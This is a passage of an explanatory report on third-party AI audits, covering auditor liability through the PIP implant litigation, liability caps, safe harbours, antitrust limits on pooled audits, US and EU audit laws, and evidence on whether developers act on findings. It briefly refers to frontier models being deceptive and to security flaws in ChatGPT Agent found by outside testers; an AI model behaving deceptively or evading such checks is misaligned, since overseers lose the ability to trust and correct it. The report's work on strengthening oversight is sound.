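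New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a single mistake could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a new trial for fraud, because an auditor who claims to have checked the books but has no real basis for believing they are accurate may be deceiving readers.

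New York later let a party that hadn't hired the auditor sue it for carelessness if the auditor knew that party would rely on the report for a particular purpose and its conduct towards that party showed that it knew. Many other states go further and protect a limited group that the auditor meant to inform, even if the auditor didn't know their names.

The House of Lords took a similar position in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, a British electronics company, and then took it over after seeing accounts that reported a profit of £1.3 million. It alleged that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. The judges held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty of care, either as an outside investor or as a shareholder buying more shares. The law requires an audit so that shareholders can jointly supervise the directors, and Caparo had used it to make investment decisions.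 The auditor could foresee that an investor would read the accounts, but a duty also required a close enough relationship between them and had to be fair, just and reasonable.

On this reasoning, the employers that commissioned the audit can sue the auditor, and so probably can later customers whom the auditor agreed in writing to include. A twenty-first employer that finds the report online probably can't. That seems fair when that employer paid nothing and the auditor didn't know about it. But it is a problem for institutions that accept a recognised audit, so they should get the auditor to accept a duty to them in writing before they cancel their own audits.

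None of this quite fits the rejected applicants, who never read the report. English courts have been more willing to protect strangers from injury than from financial loss. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an inspector who had certified a light aircraft owed a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed. In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a society that inspects ships let a damaged ship sail, but owed no duty to the owners of the cargo lost when it sank. The applicants' lost wages look more like the cargo owners' loss than the passenger's injury.

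### The breast implant litigation

French courts have been more generous to people harmed by a certified product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold about a million breast implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024), and filled many of them with an unauthorised silicone gel. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its "notified body", a private firm that a government appoints to check device makers under EU law. TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and design file.

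French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. The women turned to the certifier.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggests that a device may not comply with the rules, the notified body must take all the steps needed to do its job. Since then, the parties have disputed whether TÜV had such evidence.

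The judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), explains why the French judges thought it did. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. It had removed the unauthorised gel from its purchasing database but had not falsified its records of the approved gel, and TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004. Asking the supplier would have confirmed that PIP was filling the implants with something else. A surprise visit would also have confirmed it, because PIP's staff hid the other gel only when they knew that auditors were coming.

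TÜV had objected that the comparison was harder than it sounds. It said an auditor would have had to pick one gel out of many raw materials, allow for old stock and work out how much each product needed, which nobody does without a reason for suspicion. It also argued that the implants' reported rupture rate stayed around 0.04%, in line with other makers', until 2007. These arguments are reasonable for a small shortfall but less convincing for a year with no purchases at all.

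The court upheld the finding of fault against both TÜV's German company and the French sister company that had worked as its subcontractor. A firm that does only part of an audit may therefore be liable along with the firm that signs it. But the court annulled the award of damages because the appeal judges had held TÜV responsible for implants sold since April 2001. The fraud began in late 2002, and the auditors should have caught it in November 2004. The court sent the question of damages to the appeal court in Lyon.

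Courts elsewhere disagreed. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, the last of them final by November 2023, and dismissals of claims in Belgium, Italy and Spain. The company points out that PIP's managers were convicted of defrauding it, but a victim of fraud can also have been careless.

In France the claims have continued. In January 2024, 14 years after the fraud came to light, a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, and TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal. *Product Liability and Safety* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2026) reports that the Cour de cassation held later that month, and again in June, that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections it should have made.

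The law firm CMS observed in *French PIP/TÜV decision* that an early ruling seemed to make certifiers liable to distributors as well as patients. If a French court treated a hiring tool the same way, employers and applicants might both have claims against the auditor. If the employers' invoices showed that the tool had scored 4,000 people, but the vendor supplied only 3,100 records, an auditor that never asked about the other 900 would be in much the same position as TÜV in November 2004. The auditor would still owe nothing for people the tool rejected before the audit.

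Applicants would also have to prove that the version that scored them was the one audited. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence admitted 13,456 women's claims but turned away 6,205 others because their documents did not show that they had the implant model TÜV had certified.

### Release letters, caps and insurance

Auditors try to settle most questions of liability in advance by contract. Before an outsider may read a report, the auditor often asks for a release letter, in which the reader agrees not to sue over its contents. Under a reliance letter, the auditor instead accepts a duty to a named reader, with liability usually capped at a fixed sum. Institutions should check which of the two they are signing, because under a release letter they can read the report but have no claim against the auditor if it is wrong.

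Contracts with paying clients usually cap liability, and pooling can reduce the amount each client can recover without anyone noticing. Suppose the auditor limits its total liability to three times its $200,000 fee, and the vendor limits its liability to each employer to a year's subscription of $50,000. If both are at fault, each employer's $300,000 loss divides as follows.

| | One pooled audit | Separate audits at the same fee |
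|---|---|---|
| Employer's share of the audit fee | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Most it can recover from the vendor | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Most it can recover from the auditor | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| Loss it must bear itself | $220,000 | $0 |

The employers cut both their fees and their protection by 95%. They could instead ask for a cap of $300,000 per employer, which would raise the auditor's maximum liability from $600,000 to $6 million. If insurance for the extra $5.4 million cost 2% a year, each employer's share would be $5,400 a year.

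A low cap also weakens the auditor's reason to be careful. The auditor in the earlier example stood to lose $150,000 by being honest. A cap of $600,000 would cut its expected penalty for a false report to $30,000.

Removing every cap would not solve the problem. A small firm can't pay $6 million, so liability beyond its assets and insurance adds no further deterrent. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors have far less capital than AI developers and may face liability out of proportion to their fees. Auditors may therefore sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most valuable. Others might accept the work but narrow the scope until the report covers almost nothing. German law takes a middle course for auditors of listed companies' accounts, capping liability for ordinary negligence at €16 million and leaving it uncapped for gross negligence.

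Insurance can be limited in amount, territory and time. A French court ruled that PIP's policy with Allianz covered at most €3 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. Split among the 13,456 women with admissible claims in Aix, that would have been about €223 each. DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants* reports that the EU's Court of Justice also let the policy cover only people affected in France. Professional policies often cover only claims made while they are in force, and discrimination can take years to surface. The employers should require the auditor to have cover in every country where they hire, and to keep it for several years after the report.

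### What an auditor risks by testing

The company being examined may also take action against an auditor, particularly one that tests without an invitation. A vendor's terms of service may forbid automated queries or fictitious applicants, and an auditor that breaks them can lose its account or face a claim for breach of contract.

Auditors could also face criminal charges under computer-misuse law, though US courts have narrowed it. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court concluded that researchers would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by creating fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, even if this broke the sites' terms. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. In 2022 the Department of Justice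 told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Companies can still bring civil claims, however, and testing for bias isn't obviously security research. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council raised this second problem with existing protections at a workshop in October 2024, and wanted the law to cover bias and harmful outputs explicitly (Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024)).

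An invited auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, which limits whom it can tell if it finds something illegal. US trade-secret law protects people who report a suspected violation in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but not people who tell the other 19 employers. The agreement should therefore name everyone who may receive the findings.

Data protection matters most when the employers pool their records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, ethnicity and health are special categories of data that an organisation may process only on limited grounds. Employers that jointly decide why and how to use the records are joint controllers. Each one responsible for a breach can owe an affected applicant full compensation, and can then try to recover a share from the others. An employer with excellent security could therefore have to pay when a laptop is stolen from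 another employer. Sending only counts instead of individual records, where the audit allows it, reduces that risk.

Auditors who publish a report risk being sued for defamation. Under English law, a company must prove that a statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, and the defences include truth, honest opinion and public interest. An auditor is safer writing that the tool selected 30% of men and 22% of women in a stated sample than writing that the vendor "builds sexist software". But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend against, and Brundage and colleagues think fear of one could deter auditors whose honest findings might hurt a company's sales or share price.

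### Safe harbours and the liability gap

Speakers at the 2024 workshop broadly agreed that outside evaluators need safe harbours like those that many companies' disclosure policies already give security researchers. But disclosure is more complicated for AI. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described finding flaws that affected both a developer's model and every product built on it, with no settled rule about whom to tell.

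Brundage and colleagues support a safe harbour only under conditions. The auditor must

- test in good faith, under rules of engagement disclosed beforehand;
- report flaws responsibly;
- not copy out or misuse sensitive information;
- not do anything that would break other laws.

In return for keeping to the conditions, the auditor would get protection from legal claims and from technical retaliation, such as a suspended account. After a dispute, a court or other body could decide whether the auditor had kept to them. Developers needn't wait for legislation, because they can publish a binding permission to test and a binding promise not to retaliate.

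They also warn of a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of an audit. This could happen in the hiring case if a new law let the vendor defend itself by producing a clean audit and also shielded the auditor from claims over its conclusions. The applicants could then sue only the employers. If the law gave the employers the same defence, the applicants would bear the whole $6 million.

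Legislators can avoid this by protecting auditors who submit invented applications in good faith from the vendor, but not from clients who relied on a careless report. Shielding auditors from those clients would remove the incentive that liability was meant to provide. Brundage and colleagues warn that accountability becomes diluted when many parties share the work, so a contract for an audit by several organisations can name one firm that answers for the whole report and let it recover money from the others.

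### What rivals may share

The 20 employers probably count as competitors under the law, even if one runs hospitals and another sells furniture. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice say in their January 2025 guidelines on business practices affecting workers that companies can compete for staff whether or not they sell the same things. According to the guidelines, exchanging sensitive information about pay can be illegal, including when it passes through a third party or an algorithm. Using a vendor or auditor as an intermediary therefore isn't enough to make an exchange legally safe.

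An audit needs little information that is sensitive in this sense. The employers can discuss test methods, security weaknesses, the version of the model and the criteria for a pass. They should not discuss salaries, future vacancies or how much each is willing to pay the vendor. Selection counts fall in between, because an employer that reports 400 applicants and 120 interviews every month shows its rivals how fast it is hiring. The AUDITOPUS protocol would send such figures to every member. An auditor could avoid this by collecting the counts and returning only totals.

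The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors recommend similar precautions. Companies can restrict raw data to a "clean team" of people who have no part in commercial decisions, or give it to an independent third party, and circulate only aggregated or older figures. The guidelines also say joint buying is unlikely to raise competition concerns when the buyers' combined share is at most 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Companies that split an auditor's fee will nearly always be within that limit. The 20 employers might exceed it if they made up most of the vendor's market and negotiated its subscription price together.

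American companies have less guidance. The FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and referred businesses to the statutes and court decisions.

### When a refusal to buy becomes a boycott

The hardest case is a vendor that refuses or fails the audit. Under FTC guidance, any company may decide by itself not to deal with another, so each employer can drop the tool after reading the report. But an agreement among competitors to do so may be an illegal boycott, especially if they have combined market power, so employers take a legal risk if they all agree to drop the tool.

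A group boycott can be unlawful even if its members have a good motive. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs, and the US Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful even if the copying was too. In 2013, the EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly against three Slovak banks that had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a currency dealer. The banks argued that Akcenta was operating without a licence, but the court found this irrelevant because enforcing the licensing rules was the authorities' job.

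Employers can still bargain together for an audit. Under the Commission's guidelines, it is not normally illegal in itself for joint buyers to threaten to break off talks or pause their purchases to get better terms. Demanding the audit clause at renewal looks like ordinary bargaining if the clause is the real aim, but much less so if one of the 20 employers sells a rival tool.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how a company can use a safety process against a competitor. An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on the society's committee for the relevant code. He helped arrange an inquiry to the society about a newer rival's device, and the society's reply implied that the device was unsafe. His company's sales staff then showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although its management had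 not known of the scheme.

The earlier suggestions to keep the vendor's competitors out of votes and give the vendor a right of reply would help here too. The report should state what the auditor found without advising members to buy or cancel. A competition lawyer can attend the meetings and stop any discussion of who plans to leave the vendor. Each employer then decides alone and records its reasons.

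## What obliges a company to accept auditors and act on findings

Competition law makes it risky for the 20 employers to agree to drop a vendor that refuses an audit. Legislatures can require companies to give auditors access, but few had done so by December 2026, and most of the new rules apply only to developers of the largest general-purpose models. The two American state laws in the table cover "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

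| | White House accord | California's SB 53 | Illinois's SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary pledge | Law since January 2026 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Law, with fines since August 2026 |
| Companies covered | Six signatories | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models |
| Who picks the auditor | The company | No auditor required | The company | The European Commission |
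| Access owed | Left open | None | All materials "reasonably necessary" | The model and, on request, its source code |
| Sharing one audit | Left open | – | An equivalent federal audit could count | One evaluation serves the whole EU |
| Who sees the report | Left open | – | The public and the state, with redactions | The Commission |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

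### A promise to hire auditors by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September 2026 and agreed on deadlines in December. By 31 December, each will hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety, and will announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

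Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its pledge by signing a contract on 30 December for an audit that never produces a report. The pledge is voluntary, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it. But it commits six rivals to the same step at the same time, so none of them has to worry about being the only one to admit auditors.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to describe how they use outside assessors. They must also report how much those assessors were involved in testing each new model, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

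*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. AI companies have much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. Officials can then learn about the risks before they write stricter rules. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluators and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Verification is the weaker half of the approach, because SB 53 gives no outside body a right to test a model or read a developer's files. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the incident reports.

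The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the act passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to five.

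The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, including the rule that a developer must follow its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company with a lax framework could pass easily, while precise and demanding promises would give the auditor more grounds to find a violation, for which the state can fine the company.

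Auditors are entitled to unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read on its premises and forbid note-taking. The act mentions "materials" but not interviews, even though the auditor must assess whether the managers responsible for safety have enough authority. Its whistleblower section protects certain employees who report dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or their own superiors. The list does not include auditors, so the section would not clearly protect an employee fired for talking to one.

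The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify what it removed. State officials also get a redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted copies that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, but gives officials no clear right to demand one.

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties. Wilson Sonsini points out that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits, but California lets employees sue over retaliation. Customers who doubt an audit in Illinois would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

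Other states are still deciding who may conduct audits. California's SB 813, which the legislature approved in August (MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026)), requires a state agency to convene groups to write standards for "independent verification organizations". A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* lists all three measures as enacted, but as it describes them, none requires a developer to hire an auditor. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share many of the same ideas, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

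Requiring AI auditors to register could keep out incompetent firms, but it could also stop a university from testing a product without the vendor's approval. According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a mid-2026 version of California's legislation defined an AI auditor as someone who audits "on behalf of a third party". Under that wording, a researcher working on her own behalf would probably not need to register, while a firm hired by a group of 20 employers probably would.

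None of these laws specifies what a customer of the audited company should receive. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a sensible division in which the company and the body that supervises the auditor would get the full report. A business that uses the model would get the findings about its own use, without the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a statement of the scope, result and limitations, and anonymous patterns across many audits would also help public reporting. The 20 employers would most need the report on their own use, which Illinois does not require.

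### Bills in Congress

No federal law requires these audits. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

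An earlier House draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte took up Illinois's idea of independent audits and would have expanded it dramatically, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Lawmakers disagree about safety and about whether federal rules should replace state ones, and the draft Great American AI Act addresses both disputes (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Illinois officials can designate a federal law whose requirements, including third-party audits, are equivalent to or stricter than the state's. A developer that complies with that federal law will also satisfy Illinois, so one audit could meet both requirements.

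*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. That authority has power because most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it. If membership of an AI body were optional, a company that disliked its findings could leave and keep selling its models.

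### What the European Union can demand

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient or if the Commission is investigating risks across the EU. No American regulator has this power under these state laws. The Commission can also demand access to the model and the source code. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million for refusing, while Illinois caps the first fine at $1 million.

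These evaluations are at the Commission's discretion. The act requires developers to test their models that pose "systemic risk", but lets them run the tests themselves. The commitment to use outside evaluators is in the code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each such model unless it is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or they search early and find nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

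The code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, and evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that access to a developer's live internal systems has been rare, although inspectors routinely work on site in fields such as nuclear power.

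Hiring tools come under a separate part of the AI Act, on high-risk systems. That part's main duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once the duties apply, vendors of hiring software will still be able to certify their own compliance, because the act requires an outside assessor for some biometric systems but not for recruitment.

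National authorities will be able to inspect the vendor's documents and data. Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets them propose joint investigations, with each other or with the Commission, into types of high-risk system that pose a serious risk in at least two member states. The Commission's AI Office helps to coordinate these investigations. A joint investigation could suit a hiring tool that employers use in ten countries, because no single authority would have all the records. If the tool runs on a rented model and an authority can't get the information it needs about that model, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain it. But the act does not oblige any authority to join an investigation, and employers have no right to start one.

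The Illinois law would not help the 20 employers. Their vendor is too small, and "catastrophic risk" in the act means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

### How often companies visibly respond

An audit can satisfy all of these laws without changing anything at the company. The most thorough study of what happens after outsiders report a problem is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. They collected 449 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations.

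1. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.
2. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
3. Of the findings, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

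They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They also found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings. Only one case involved binding action.

The 86% includes any problem that a company fixed without announcing it. If developers had fixed half of the 154 this way, they would have acted on 25 + 77 = 102 of the 179, or 57%. A company may also have good reason not to announce a fix, since describing it can help people get around it. But a company could also get credit for announcing a safeguard that doesn't work, because the researchers counted announcements and did not retest the models. Findings from August 2026 had been public for only about three months when the study appeared.

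OpenAI came close to what the researchers were looking for when it announced that it had fixed the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and credited the US institute that had found them. Security flaws may be unusually easy to handle this way because a tester can show that the attack no longer works, whereas it is harder to show that a model has stopped being deceptive.

The study gives good reason to doubt that outsiders can tell when a company has acted on a finding, but weaker evidence that companies ignore findings. Casper and his colleagues also compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend similar formal procedures in AI for companies to respond to a finding and for somebody to verify the remedy.

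### What makes a response likelier

Publishing a company's name along with its results seems to help get the company to act on them. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, and published the error rates. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with two more companies in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

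| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had improved by the second, and they then did better than Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the second audit. Amazon and Kairos may also have improved over the year, but nobody had measured them at the start. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, so some of the gains could have come from tuning the software to those photographs.

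Deadlines put further pressure on a company, especially when the findings are published afterwards. Google's Project Zero looks for security flaws in software and normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Its *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that makers had fixed 351 (93%) of the 376 flaws it raised under that deadline from 2019 to 2021. Most software flaws are easier to repair than a model's behaviour, so AI developers might not match that figure, but they would still have to explain publicly why they had missed a deadline.

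The Illinois act requires a developer to publish its audit report within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for fixing what the auditor found and does not guarantee a retest before the next annual audit. By comparison, medical device makers in the five-country scheme have 15 days to submit a plan for each failure.

Customers can add financial pressure if they can leave. Suppose fixing the hiring tool would cost the vendor $300,000, and each of the 20 employers pays it $50,000 a year. Losing one customer would cost the vendor less in a year than the repair, but losing seven would cost it $350,000. Employers can create that risk without a boycott if each one negotiates a contract that lets it leave without penalty when the vendor misses a repair deadline or fails the retest.

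This works for aircraft parts because manufacturers can buy from another accredited supplier. It works less well for a hospital whose sepsis model comes with its record-keeping software, or a company that has built its products around one AI model. These customers can't easily switch, so they need a right to have problems fixed more than a right to leave the supplier.

### Whether to make audits compulsory

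Opponents of mandatory audits can point to the shortage of auditors. Developers may all be looking for them at the same time, as the six signatories of the accord now are. The existing candidates also face political suspicion. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work.

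The shortage of auditors depends on how many companies a mandate covers. Suppose ten developers each need 15 specialists for three months. That is 450 months of work, or about 38 people for a year. The few hundred full-time specialists counted by Brundage and colleagues could feasibly do that. A mandate to audit every hiring tool would need many more auditors, though with more common skills. Illinois also left almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first compulsory audits, which gives firms time to train staff.

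Immature tests are a harder problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that giving evaluators access does not by itself make their results useful. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published accounts of outside assessments often leave out the methods. Companies also frequently update a system without giving assessors access to reassess it. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for these models.

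Lawmakers could start by mandating audits of what auditors already know how to check, such as whether a vendor keeps version records, restricts access to its model and reports selection rates correctly, even if nobody has a dependable test for deception. Companies and auditors may then settle for checking paperwork. The compulsory audits in Gujarat and New York are both evidence against unenforced mandates. But Gujarat's auditors improved under better rules, so lawmakers also have the option of improving a bad mandate.

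*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI developers and that the evaluators are not truly independent. If a developer may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, a weak test that finds nothing helps the developer go ahead. This objection is strong against the rules in Illinois and California, where no regulator has to approve a release, but weaker against a law like the proposed MONITOR Act, under which the developer would need permission first. A regulator that grants permission also needs evidence, though, and without outside evaluations it would have to rely on the developer's own.

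Cost matters most for small companies. A $200,000 audit would cost a developer at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold 0.04% of its revenue. It would cost a hiring-software vendor a fifth of its revenue if its only customers were 20 employers paying $50,000 each. Exempting small vendors would spare them this cost but leave their tools unaudited, and a biased tool can harm thousands of people even if its maker is small. A law could instead require small vendors to admit auditors paid by their customers, as EU banks' contracts for critical technology already do.
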